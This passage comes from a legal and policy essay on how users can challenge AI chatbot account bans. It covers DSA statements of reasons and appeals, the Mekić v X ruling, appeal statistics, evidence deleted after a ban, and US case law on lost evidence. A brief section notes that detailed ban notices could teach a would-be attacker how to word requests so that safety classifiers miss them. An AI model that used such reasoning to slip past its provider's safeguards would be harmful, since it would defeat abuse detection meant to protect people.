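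It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan cites a Politico report that it leaves the chatbot's conversations largely uncovered. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and suggests that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even if it does, OpenAI would only have to examine the chat function's effects on society.

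The designation could still help banned users indirectly. The risks OpenAI must assess include effects on fundamental rights, and a pattern of unexplained bans might count as such a risk. Auditors and researchers could also find out whether users in general receive proper notices, which no single user can do.

### What a statement of reasons must contain

If Article 17 does apply, its third paragraph lists what the company must tell the user. For an account ban, the list works as follows:

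- **(a) The restriction.** The company must say that it has suspended or terminated the account and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries.
- **(b) The facts.** It must give "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision", including, where relevant, whether someone reported the user or the company found the material itself. It names the person who reported her only if this is strictly necessary.
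- **(c) Automation.** Where applicable, it must say whether it used automated means to make the decision and whether an automated system detected the content.
- **(d) Illegality.** If it thinks the content was illegal, it must cite the law and explain why the content broke it.
- **(e) Breach of terms.** If it relies on its own rules, it must cite the rule and explain why the content was incompatible with it.
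- **(f) Redress.** It must explain how the user can challenge the decision, including by internal appeal, dispute settlement or court action where these are available.

Under the fourth paragraph, the information must be clear and as precise and specific as reasonably possible in the circumstances. It must also let the user effectively use the available ways to challenge the decision.

Item (e) will usually matter more than item (d) for AI accounts. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that all the moderation it carried out on its own initiative was based on its terms. Item (c) could help a user who learns from it that no person took part in the decision, since that is part of what she needs for a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR. But item (c) does not entitle her to the score, the threshold or the classifier's error rate.

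The most important words for the novelist are "facts and circumstances relied on". A company could read them narrowly and disclose only that its systems had detected prohibited content. If its reviewer saw only a score, the company could even argue that the score was the only fact it relied on. That might be an accurate answer to item (b). But item (e) also requires the company to explain why the user's information, which here is what the novelist typed, broke the rule, and a score of 0.93 does not explain that.

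### Two notices for the same ban

Suppose that on 16 January 2026 a company bans the novelist for the question about toxins she asked two days earlier. It could send her this notice:

> We have permanently disabled your account because our systems detected a violation of our usage policy. The category was poisons, and the risk score was 0.93. You can appeal using the form in your account.

Or it could send this one:

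> We permanently disabled your account in all countries on 16 January 2026. On 14 January, in the chat you named "Chapter 9", you asked how fast a certain toxin acts and whether a post-mortem would detect it. Section 3 of our usage policy prohibits asking for help to poison someone. We concluded that you were asking for such help because you asked both questions and nothing else in the chat suggested a harmless purpose. An automated system found the chat, and an employee read it before we decided. Nobody reported you. You can appeal using the form linked below, ask a certified dispute settlement body to review our decision, or go to court.

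The second notice is written as if the company accepts that it is an online platform, because otherwise it would not have to offer out-of-court dispute settlement. The table compares both notices with Article 17(3), except for item (d), which does not apply because the ban is based on the company's own rules.

| Requirement | First notice | Second notice |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Restriction | Met | Met |
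| (b) Facts | Not met: no date or passage, and no word on whether anyone reported her | Met |
| (c) Automation | Partly met: a machine detected the content, but who decided? | Met |
| (e) Rule and explanation | Not met: a category but no explanation | Met |
| (f) Redress | Partly met: only the company's own form | Met |

The first notice also fails the test in the fourth paragraph. The novelist has asked about several poisons over several weeks, so she does not know which question to explain. She can only write in an appeal that she never meant any harm. After reading the second notice, she could send the outline of Chapter 9 and point out that her murderer needs the poison to go undetected until Chapter 14. She could also object that the employee had read one chat and ignored the others in which she planned the book.

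The second notice probably contains more than Article 17 requires, since the article does not expressly require the company to quote or paraphrase the passage. If the novelist still has the chat, its date and title might be enough for her to find the question. If she has deleted it, the date and title would tell her very little, and she could not challenge the decision effectively unless the company described the passage.

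The company's duty to send the notice applies "at the latest from the date that the restriction is imposed", according to the text of Article 17 in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The company will normally still have the flagged text on that date. A detailed notice would remain in the novelist's inbox after the company had deleted the conversation, and would give her and any later reviewer far more information than a score.

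Old warnings remain a problem. Suppose again that the novelist gets a warning in 2026 and a ban in 2030 based partly on that warning. Article 17's list of restrictions does not include warnings, so the company may not have had to explain the warning while it still had the conversations. OpenAI counted warnings as suspensions of service in its 2025 report, but it may have done so only because of the categories available in the official reporting template.

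By 2030, the company would have to disclose that it had relied on the earlier violation, because that is one of the facts behind the ban. If it had kept only a label and a score, it could not explain why the earlier text broke the rule. It might argue that a vague notice is as specific as "reasonably possible" once the text is gone. The novelist could answer that the company chose to delete the text and keep using the score. She has the better argument, since a company could otherwise avoid explaining a decision by deleting the material behind it, but the Act's wording does not clearly settle the question.

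### What a Dutch court required of X

The closest case on what a notice must contain involves the social network X. In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, shared a post criticising an EU proposal to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. X's automated system wrongly associated the post with child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account. Users who searched for him could no longer find his posts, and people who did not follow him stopped seeing them in their timelines. X did not tell him about the restriction, and he found out because other users noticed it.

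Mekić paid for a Premium account, and he sued X in a small claims procedure without a lawyer. X argued that it had given him reasons in three messages, which the Amsterdam District Court (2024) compared with Article 17:

| X's message | What it told him | The court's view |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2023 | A specialist would review his request and might reply "in select cases" | Contained none of the required information |
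| 14 November 2023 | X has automated systems that look for posts linked to child sexual exploitation and may restrict them | X could not prove he had received it, and it was far too general anyway |
| 12 January 2024 | His post of 11 October had led to a temporary restriction, which X lifted after finding no violation | Incomplete: it did not describe the extent of the restriction or how to challenge it |

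The court held that X had breached Article 17. X had argued that it could not reasonably send such explanations given the number of posts on its platform, but it did not support this with evidence. The court added that the DSA requires more of large platforms.

Mekić gained little from this finding. The court refused to declare that X had acted unlawfully under the DSA, because by then he knew why X had restricted his account and had not claimed any harm from the lack of reasons. It also refused to order a new statement. An AI company could likewise send a vague notice and explain the ban only once the user sues. But a user who is still banned would have a stronger interest in a ruling than Mekić, whose restriction had ended within days.

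Mekić did better under contract law. X's terms allowed it to suspend paid services at any time and for any reason. The court found these terms unfair to consumers, declared that X had broken its contract, and awarded Mekić the $1.87 he had claimed for the period of the restriction. A paying chatbot user could make a similar argument even if the DSA did not treat her private chats as hosted. But an AI company that still trusted its classifier's result would dispute that she had followed the rules, whereas X had admitted that Mekić's post broke none.

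The court also ordered X to give Mekić a proper contact point under Article 12 of the DSA, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay, up to €100,000. Article 12 applies to all intermediary services, including search engines, and the contact point can't rely solely on automated tools. ChatGPT users therefore have this right whether or not private chats count as hosting. OpenAI's DSA help page lists an AI chat interface as its contact point for EU users and also gives a telephone number.

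X's November message closely resembles the first of the two sample notices. It described what X's systems do in general and left Mekić to guess which post they had flagged. The January letter identified the post, and the court did not criticise it for not explaining how the detection system worked. This suggests that a company can comply by identifying the content and the reason without revealing its methods.

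The judgment has limited weight as a precedent for AI accounts because it comes from a small claims procedure, X is plainly an online platform, and anyone could still read the post. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) called it the first ruling he knew of on the duty to state reasons.

### Whether detailed reasons help people evade the rules

Techdirt, a technology blog, responded to the ruling with a common objection to Article 17: websites would have to explain themselves to trolls, and could no longer quietly limit a malicious user who would open a new account if he knew about the restriction. The stakes may be higher for AI companies, because someone who wants to poison a relative could learn from the second sample notice not to ask about the toxin and the post-mortem in the same chat.

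Leerssen accepts that explanations can help spammers and cybercriminals and are costly to provide at scale, but he regards both concerns as mostly theoretical for now, because platforms give users too little information far more often than too much. He also points out that Article 17 has narrow exceptions, such as for commercial spam, but no general exception for when giving reasons would be inconvenient or risky. A company therefore can't refuse to send a notice merely because the user might be dangerous.

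The provider can still choose what to include, because the duty to be as specific as is "reasonably possible" leaves room to withhold the threshold, the classifier's instructions and the signals that link one account to another. An attacker already knows the passage, because he wrote it. He may also have learned before the ban which requests get blocked, since Anthropic's systems can stop Claude from replying during a conversation.

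The objection is more persuasive for bans based on patterns. If a company identifies an attacker from hundreds of slightly different requests across several accounts, listing all the relevant messages could show him how it connected them. The notice could instead give a few examples, the dates and the rule. That would let an innocent user say that someone else sent the messages, or that she was testing her own software, without revealing how the company found the pattern.

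The cost of writing statements is a more practical problem for a company that bans millions of accounts in six months. Husovec notes that nothing in Article 17 prevents an automated system from writing them, and he expects large platforms to use one. The classifier that flagged the novelist could draft her notice in seconds, but Chance and Chang's results suggest that its explanation might not give the real reason for the flag. The date and the quoted passage are safer, because the company can copy them directly from the conversation before deleting it.

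## Appealing to the company that imposed the ban

An internal appeal is the cheapest way for the novelist to get her account back. The company can restore the account as soon as it agrees with her, and at this stage it probably still has the flagged text. But the company is reviewing its own decision, and it will find a mistake only if the reviewer considers something the classifier did not.

### What counts as a real review

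In a real review, someone with the authority to lift the ban looks at something beyond the original score and label, such as the flagged passage, the surrounding chats, the account's login records or the user's explanation.

If an employee opens the novelist's appeal, sees "poisons, 0.93" again and confirms the ban, they have checked only that the company acted on the score in its records. Running the same classifier again provides almost no new evidence, and a different model may well make the same mistake.

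An AI system could still be useful in a review if the company gave it more material. The classifier may have judged only a single conversation. A model could search weeks of plot notes in seconds and point the employee to relevant passages, such as the outline of Chapter 9, to check before deciding. This might well be more thorough than a review by a moderator working alone.

A company can still properly review a ban after deleting the flagged conversation, but it can correct fewer mistakes, mainly those that left evidence elsewhere, such as in a stolen account's login records.

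A company may also claim that its staff reviewed a ban without explaining what they looked at. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the notice, in which Anthropic cited a high volume of automated signals and said its team had reviewed them "to validate our system's findings". The notice did not specify which rule Belo had broken.

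Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, appealed and complained in a viral post on X. More than 15 hours later he announced that Anthropic had restored the accounts, according to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*. Anthropic told him it had investigated the appeal, and apologised. Molina concluded that the ban was apparently a false positive. Outsiders can't tell whether the publicity helped, or what the team had examined before the ban. If the team confirmed only that the signals existed, it could not have caught a classifier's mistake.

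Real reviews take time, but the cost seems manageable for a large company. Even if each review took an hour, long enough to read a good deal of context, Anthropic could have handled the appeals it received in the first half of 2026 with about 275 reviewers on duty every day.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 20 of the DSA requires something close to a real review, but only from online platforms. The novelist would therefore have a better claim to this protection if she had also published a custom assistant.

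Where the article applies, users can complain electronically and free of charge about the suspension or termination of their account. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2022) gives them at least six months to do so. The platform must handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner", give reasons for its decision, and tell the user about dispute settlement bodies and other ways to challenge it.

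The platform must lift the ban if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds to conclude that the user's content did not break the rules, or if it shows that her conduct "does not warrant the measure taken". The novelist could therefore concede that her question about toxins looked alarming and argue that a warning would have been enough.

Platforms must also make it easy to submit "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated complaints". Such a complaint is very difficult to write when the company won't identify the flagged passage.

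The rule allows some automation, but suitably qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and a platform can't leave them entirely to automated systems. The second requirement is better read as meaning that a person has to contribute to each decision. A company might argue that it complies if one qualified employee oversees thousands of automated refusals, but that reading would leave the second requirement with little effect.

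Article 20 does not specify what that person must look at. The best argument that they must look beyond the score rests on the word "diligent", since a reviewer who could have read the conversation and chose not to was hardly diligent. The argument is weaker if the company no longer has the conversation, because the reviewer may have examined everything that was left.

One honest appeal should carry little risk under Article 23. The rule requires a platform to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, but the platform must first warn the user and assess each case individually. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, counted about 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, almost all of them on YouTube.

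### Six months to appeal, but 30 days until deletion

Suppose the novelist deletes her plot chats on 10 January 2026, and the company bans and notifies her on 16 January. If Article 20 applies, she can appeal until at least 16 July. But Anthropic and OpenAI normally remove deleted chats within 30 days, so hers would be gone by 9 February. If she appealed in the remaining five months, a reviewer would see her question about toxins without the plot that explained it.

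Anthropic would probably still have the flagged question, but a ChatGPT user can't be sure that OpenAI will keep even the disputed passage for six months.

The six months begin when the platform informs the user of the decision "in accordance with" Article 17, which sets out what a statement of reasons must contain. A user who received only a vague notice could argue that the period had not started. This argument might make a late appeal possible, but it would not recover deleted evidence.

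Article 20 does not expressly require a platform to preserve chats while a user can still appeal. The novelist could argue that a six-month right to appeal is of little use if the evidence disappears after one month. The company could answer that she deleted the chats herself, and that the GDPR bars it from keeping personal data longer than necessary. That answer is convincing for chats that had disappeared before the ban, when nobody had any reason to keep them, but less convincing for chats still awaiting deletion on 16 January, because from that day the company knew she might appeal.

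Her safest course is to send a restriction request immediately, asking the company not to delete those chats, and to write the appeal after she has gathered her evidence. A hasty appeal is risky because the company may not accept a second one.

Old warnings are harder to challenge under Article 20, because its list of contestable decisions does not include warnings. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, however, invites users to email the company if they think a warning was a mistake, and OpenAI lists warnings among the enforcement actions that users can appeal. If the novelist gets a warning, she should contest it at once, while the company still has the text.

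### How Anthropic and OpenAI handle appeals

Anthropic's appeal form goes to its Safeguards team, which "can further investigate" why the company disabled the account. If Anthropic has paused an organisation because of unusual activity, members can click a button to request a review. Anthropic warns on the same page that replies are taking longer than normal. It does not promise that a person will decide the appeal, and it does not explain what its reviewers can see.

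A banned ChatGPT user appeals through the link in OpenAI's email, or through a separate form if she can't open the email. If she never received the email, she has to contact support by chat. OpenAI asks for the account's identification numbers, relevant context about how she used it, the dates when someone else may have had access, and details of any unauthorised card charges. Someone whose account was stolen can answer most of these questions, but a user whose words the classifier wrongly flagged can make her case only in response to the request for "context".

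In its DSA report for 2024, OpenAI stated that a human agent reviews appeals against terminations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may reassess" its decision in light of any additional information, and will reverse it if the appeal succeeds. The different wording does not prove that the practice changed. According to OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act*, the company aims to finish reviewing UK appeals within 10 business days, although complex cases may take longer.

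Some users believe that no one read their appeals. In November 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT reported that a ChatGPT subscriber of about four years described being refused twice, once within a few minutes and once within about a minute. Another user reported waiting about an hour, according to *曝 ChatGPT 突现封号风波，200 美元 Pro 用户也遭殃* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The site cautioned that the complaints did not prove that the bans were connected or mistaken.

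Claude users have made similar complaints. In *Меня заблокировали в Claude*, a writer for the Russian site AppleInsider.ru says Anthropic paused his account in October 2026 over "unusual activity". The company told him a review would take up to 10 days, then sent a final refusal in less than three without explaining what had been unusual.

These reports come from the users themselves. A quick refusal does not prove that a machine made it, because an employee could confirm within a minute that an uploaded file matched a known illegal image, or that a user was in an unsupported country. But nobody could read several weeks of conversations in that time. If the reports are accurate, a refusal that quick in a case like the novelist's would almost certainly have involved no real review.

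### What the appeal figures can and cannot show

Anthropic has published totals for four half-years in transparency reports dated February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last two columns are calculated from its rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
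| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Bans and appeals both grew about eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals grew about 25-fold, so the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at finding them. One large batch of wrongful bans could also have produced many of the reversals.

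The mix of bans may have changed as well. In the first two reports, Anthropic listed only usage policy violations as grounds for a ban. Since January 2026 it has also listed breaches of its terms of service and using Claude from unsupported regions. A user banned over her location could win an appeal by proving where she lives, without anyone looking at her chats. If such cases are now more common, the higher success rate might have little to do with classifiers.

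Neither percentage measures the share of bans that were wrongful. The 42,000 reversals were 0.4% of the bans in that half-year, which would equal that share only if every innocent user had appealed and won. The 10.6% would equal it only if the people who appealed were typical of everyone Anthropic banned and its reviewers were always right. In that case, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been mistakes.

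People who appeal are probably not typical of banned users. Someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, so innocent users may be overrepresented. But many innocent people who rarely used the service may not have bothered to appeal either. Reviewers' decisions are also an unreliable guide to whether a ban was wrongful, since a reviewer who sees only a score will uphold most wrongful bans. Reviewers may also reverse some bans out of leniency, even though the user did break a rule. The periods covered by appeals and decisions don't match exactly either, because the company may decide in July on an appeal filed in June.

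More detailed figures would resolve some of this uncertainty. Anthropic does not break down its totals by the reason for the ban, the product, or whether a person decided the appeal. It does separate its child-safety reports by detection method (12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from a classifier in the first half of 2026), so it could presumably break down its ban figures in a similar way.

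For services within its scope, Article 15 of the DSA requires companies to report the basis for complaints, the median time they took to decide them and the number of decisions they reversed. It does not require them to report whether the reviewer could still read the disputed text, which would be the most useful thing for someone in the novelist's position to know. If reviewers lifted 15% of bans when they had the conversation and 2% when they had only the score, many users would probably be losing their appeals because the conversation had been deleted. It would be fairest to compare bans of the same kind, because old cases may differ from recent ones in other ways.

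Platforms covered by Article 20 reverse more of their decisions on average. Users appealed 165 million decisions in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of those, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). But these appeals concern posts and other content as well as accounts, and a reviewer can often reread a disputed post in seconds. Article 20 also lets people complain when a platform rejects their report about someone else's post, so some successful appeals may have led to a post being removed.

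Companies also differ widely in how often they reverse decisions. For the second half of 2025, Maynard calculated an overall reversal rate of 39.1% among very large platforms that disclosed outcomes. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that users contested, while YouTube reversed 9.6% and Snapchat 11.8%. Anthropic's 10.6% is below the overall rate but close to YouTube's and Snapchat's. These rates don't measure how many of the refusals were right.

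### Which mistakes a company can correct in bulk

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces the company's status notices. OpenAI began investigating access problems at 13:26 UTC and announced just under two hours later that an issue had caused incorrect suspensions. It marked the incident resolved at 16:09 but was still finding more affected users five hours later. By 06:16 the next morning, it had restored their access and emailed them. The notices do not give the cause or the number of accounts. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026) lists the affected services as login and several versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

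A company can correct this kind of fault without reading anyone's chats by identifying every account the faulty process suspended and restoring them all. Discord did much the same after its image-matching error. According to LEVEL UP's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* (2026), the error let bans go through without the human review that normally comes first. Records of which accounts had missed that review would have been enough to find them, even if Discord had deleted the images.

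Bulk correction works because this kind of fault is unrelated to whether a particular user broke the rules. If a classifier instead misreads some conversations and correctly flags others, restoring every account it flagged would also readmit the real violators. In the earlier example, where 1 in 1,000 accounts broke a rule, the company would restore 9,500 violators along with 9,990 innocent users. It might accept that if the violators were spammers, but would be unlikely to if they were planning a poisoning.

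A person banned around the time of a known fault may still struggle to show that the fault affected her. In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, rvarella reports receiving a ban email on 5 June and then an automated rejection of the appeal. OpenAI's support staff first suggested appealing again, then replied, without giving a reason, that the appropriate team had reviewed the account and would not change the outcome. rvarella asked how anyone could disprove an accusation they did not understand.

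Another user, Madbaron (2026), claims in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* that OpenAI restored the accounts of people who waited, but not of those who appealed early and lost. OpenAI's staff replied that Madbaron's ban was not part of the mass suspensions because it came a day earlier, and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. They added that support could not start a second review after a final decision.

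Outsiders can't establish who is right in either case, but OpenAI should be able to. If it logged which process suspended each account, it could tell these users whether the fault had affected them without revealing how it detects violations. It should also recheck appeals it refused before discovering a fault, since its reviewers could not have taken the fault into account.

A log of this kind would not help someone whose messages were wrongly flagged by a classifier that was working normally. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter in the cybersecurity industry describes pasting candidates' CVs into ChatGPT to screen them for jobs that involve testing companies' defences. OpenAI deactivated the account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal with what the recruiter calls a templated message. The recruiter's explanation is plausible, and a reviewer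 could probably confirm it in a few minutes by finding the CVs in the chats. If OpenAI had deleted the chats, a reviewer could tell from its logs that the classifier had run normally, but not whether it had mistaken a CV for an attack.

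## Who should lose when the evidence is gone

If OpenAI had deleted the recruiter's chats, nobody could tell whether its classifier had wrongly flagged a CV as an attack. Someone would still have to decide whether the ban should stand, and that decision would depend on a rule about missing evidence.

Courts have two main tools for handling missing evidence. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence does not settle a disputed fact. If nobody can tell whether the novelist broke the company's rule on poisons, she wins if the company has to prove that she did, but loses if she has to prove that she didn't. An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the side responsible for its absence. A court might infer, for example, that a company shredded a letter because the letter was damaging. The burden of proof matters even when nobody is to blame for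 the missing evidence, while an adverse inference usually depends on how the evidence disappeared.

In US and UK civil cases, the side with the burden of proof usually has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. A flag could meet that standard without the deleted conversations if the company showed that 91% of such flags were correct, but not if only 49% were. A company that won't disclose its classifier's precision can't show which figure is closer.

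### Three rules for a missing conversation

The simplest rule for the company is that a ban stands unless the user disproves the violation. The company could argue that it is a private business, that its classifier did flag the conversation, and that it can't store everyone's chats forever in case someone complains. But the novelist can't disprove an accusation about words nobody can read, so she would lose whether or not she was innocent. The company also sets the retention period, and under this rule it would lose fewer appeals if it deleted flagged text sooner.

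The opposite rule would overturn a ban whenever the company can't produce the text. The company made the accusation and controlled the records, so it seems fair for it to bear the risk of losing them. But someone who really had planned a poisoning could then get the ban overturned by waiting for the text to be deleted. Under Anthropic's retention periods, a flag could become useless in a dispute after two years. Companies would probably respond by keeping flagged text for as long as they keep scores, which would reduce the privacy of everyone whose chats a classifier had flagged, including innocent people.

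Under a more flexible rule, the outcome would depend on who caused the loss and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The user would win if the company had carelessly deleted text she had asked it to keep, and might lose if she had destroyed the text herself to win the dispute. This rule is fairer in individual cases but harder to apply, since someone must find out when and why the text disappeared. Deletion logs could often show this without revealing what the text said.

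### What US courts decided about lost samples

In *California v. Trombetta*, the US Supreme Court let prosecutors use breath-test results even though the police had not kept breath samples. Police in California had stopped four motorists separately and tested their breath with an Intoxilyzer. Each result was high enough for state law to presume that the driver was drunk. The officers could have preserved samples but, as was their normal practice, did not. The motorists argued that they could have used the samples to challenge the results, and a California appeal court agreed that prosecutors could not use the results.

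The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in 1984. In its opinion, published by FindLaw, the Court reasoned that the officers had acted in good faith and had not tried to hide anything, and that the samples were very unlikely to have helped the motorists. California's health department had certified the device, and each test required two independent measurements that closely agreed, with blank runs to clear out alcohol from earlier tests.

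The court added that the motorists could have challenged the results without the original breath. They had identified only a few possible sources of error: faulty calibration, interference from radio waves or from chemicals in the blood of dieters, and mistakes by the operator. A motorist could inspect the machine and its weekly calibration results, show that he had been dieting, or question the officer in court.

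Two footnotes in the opinion are more helpful to a banned user. In one, the court accepted that if the device were prone to errors, its result alone might not be enough to prove guilt. In the other, the court considered that the motorists could have chosen a blood or urine test, and the state would have kept those samples for retesting. Nobody had told the motorists that those samples would be kept, so the court refused to hold their choice against them. By the same reasoning, a provider should not blame the novelist for failing to export her chats if it never told her that she might need them.

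*Trombetta* also set a test for when the police must preserve evidence. The duty applies only if the evidence's value for clearing the suspect was apparent before the police destroyed it, and if the suspect could not reasonably get similar evidence elsewhere. This summary of the test comes from a 2021 California ruling quoted in the Alameda County District Attorney's *Gathering, Preserving, and Authenticating Evidence*.

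Four years later, in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder to complain about lost evidence. A man had abducted and sexually assaulted a 10-year-old boy, who picked Larry Youngblood out of a set of photographs. The police had collected the boy's clothing but failed to refrigerate it, and experts testified that tests on properly preserved samples might have cleared Youngblood completely. The judge told the jurors that if the state had lost or destroyed evidence, they could infer that the truth was against the state's interest, but they convicted him.

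The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, holding that losing evidence that is only "potentially useful" does not violate a defendant's right to due process unless he shows that the police acted in bad faith. The majority did not want to make the police keep everything that might conceivably matter, and noted how hard it is for courts to guess what lost evidence would have shown.

Justice Stevens agreed with the result but not with the rule. He thought some evidence could be so important that losing it would make a trial unfair even if the police had acted honestly. He considered this case different, partly because the jurors had declined to infer anything against the state, which suggested that the clothing would not have changed their minds. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, wrote that the Constitution requires a fair trial and not merely a "good faith" attempt at one.

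In 2000, newer DNA tests on the degraded evidence cleared Youngblood. The police's good faith had no bearing on whether he was guilty. The jurors had been allowed to draw an adverse inference, but this didn't protect him because they were free to trust the boy's identification instead. A company reviewer who trusts the classifier could just as easily ignore a missing conversation.

### Why a risk score is not a breath test

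A provider could use *Trombetta* to defend a ban based on an old score. The provider deleted the conversation under its normal policy, as the officers discarded the breath samples, and was not trying to hide anything. It also relies on the score as evidence, as prosecutors relied on the Intoxilyzer results, whereas the prosecutors in *Youngblood* made no use of the lost material in their main case.

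The analogy is much weaker on accuracy. A public authority had certified the Intoxilyzer, and defendants could examine its calibration records. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the precision of the classifiers behind their bans, and banned users can't inspect those classifiers. Repeated flags on similar messages are also a poor substitute for the device's two independent measurements.

The two systems also fail in different ways. The motorists could investigate all the likely faults in a breath test without the breath sample, but the novelist can't show that a classifier misread her without the conversation. So in her case, the court's point about other ways to prove innocence works against the company.

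The Due Process Clause also binds governments and not private companies, so neither case permits or forbids a provider to uphold a ban without the text. Even without the original sample, the prosecution still had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt in a public trial, where the defendant could cross-examine the officer. A user with a score and an appeal form has none of these protections. This weakens an argument a provider might make, that if a court can convict someone without the original sample, a company can close an account without the original chat.

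*Trombetta* does not bind a company, but its preservation test is still a sensible guide. Before the ban, nobody had reason to think that the novelist's plot chats might clear her. Once she appeals and identifies them as the outline of her thriller, their value is apparent. Her manuscript might partly replace them, but it would not show what else she had said in the flagged conversation. The company would therefore have a good reason to stop deleting the chats from the time of her appeal.

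### What civil courts do about lost data

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is more directly relevant because it covers lawsuits between private parties. It applies when a party loses electronic information that it should have preserved for a current or expected lawsuit. The party must have failed to take reasonable steps to keep the information, and the information must be something that cannot be restored or replaced.

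If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear how the loss happened or stopping the party that lost the information from making certain arguments. The judge must find that this party intended to deprive the other side of the information before presuming that it was unfavourable, telling the jury to presume so, or deciding the whole case against that party.

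If a company's routine policy erases the novelist's flagged conversation before anyone mentions a dispute, the company has probably done nothing wrong under this rule. If she has already written that she plans to sue, the company should suspend the deletion. But if an employee simply forgets to do so, the judge still can't tell the jury to assume the conversation would have cleared her. Outside litigation, the rule would be too generous to the company, because an internal appeal has no judge who could order lesser measures.

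The rule also applies to users. If the novelist sues and then deletes her own copy of the chats to hide something, the judge can presume the chats would have hurt her case.

In Europe, national law usually determines who must prove a breach of contract. German courts generally require a party that ends a continuing contract for good cause to prove the facts that justify ending it. A provider that bans a paying user without notice for planning a poisoning would therefore have to prove that she planned one, which would be hard with only a risk score. The provider might avoid this problem by giving notice and ending the contract without alleging a breach, if its terms and consumer law allow this. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, a term may be unfair if it lets a business end an open-ended contract without either reasonable notice or serious grounds.

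In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided two cases about Facebook's rules on hate speech. It held that Facebook could reserve the right to block accounts only if it also committed to notifying users before a block, giving the reason, and reconsidering after they replied. These requirements would help the novelist respond while the text still existed, but neither case involved deleted text.

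In two Dutch rulings, courts also expected platforms to prove their own account of events. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not show that its staff had contributed enough to the deactivations, and X could not prove that Mekić had received one of its messages. But both failures concerned the company's procedure, not whether the user had broken a rule. None of the European rulings discussed here decides who loses when an AI company has deleted the conversation behind a ban.

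### How one appeals body handles missing evidence

Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit in Dublin, applies something close to the rule that a ban should be overturned when the platform can't produce the evidence. It is one of nine dispute settlement bodies certified under Article 21 of the DSA, which lets users of online platforms seek an independent review without going to court. The Centre's chief executive, Hughes (2026), explains in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that platforms must "engage, in good faith" with these bodies but do not have to follow their decisions.

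The Centre handles disputes about services such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. It does not list any AI chatbot, so the novelist could not currently take her case there. But its work is still the best available evidence of what happens when an outside reviewer asks a company for the material behind a ban.

According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026, when a suspended user complains, the Centre asks the platform for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. If the content does not arrive within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour without judging whether the ban was right.

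The Centre began accepting disputes about suspensions in June 2025 and had received more than 14,000 requests by the end of March 2026. More than 5,000 were within its scope. It received the content and made a decision in fewer than 150 of those, and it disagreed with the platform in 35% of these decisions.

It made 7,378 default decisions over the year, across all types of dispute. Roughly 2,300 were about posts that platforms had removed or left up, which leaves about 5,000 on suspensions. Almost every suspended user who got a decision therefore won because the platform had not supplied the content.

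Some of these users had probably broken the rules, so a default decision can't count as a finding that the user was innocent. In the small group of suspensions that the Centre could review, the platform was right about two-thirds of the time. If the same were true of the 5,000 default decisions, more than 3,000 would have favoured users whose suspensions were justified. The real share could be quite different, since platforms may have been more willing to send content when it clearly supported the ban.

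The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* describes the Centre's later report, which covers October 2025 to September 2026. This period overlaps the earlier one by six months, so their totals can't be added together.

| All types of dispute | April 2025–March 2026 | October 2025–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | More than 24,000 | 43,000 |
| Decisions made | More than 10,200 | More than 16,800 |
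| Decisions after reviewing the content | Nearly 3,000 | Nearly 5,000 |
| Share of reviewed decisions that went against the platform | 59% | 74% |
| Default decisions for the user | 7,378 | About 10,000 |

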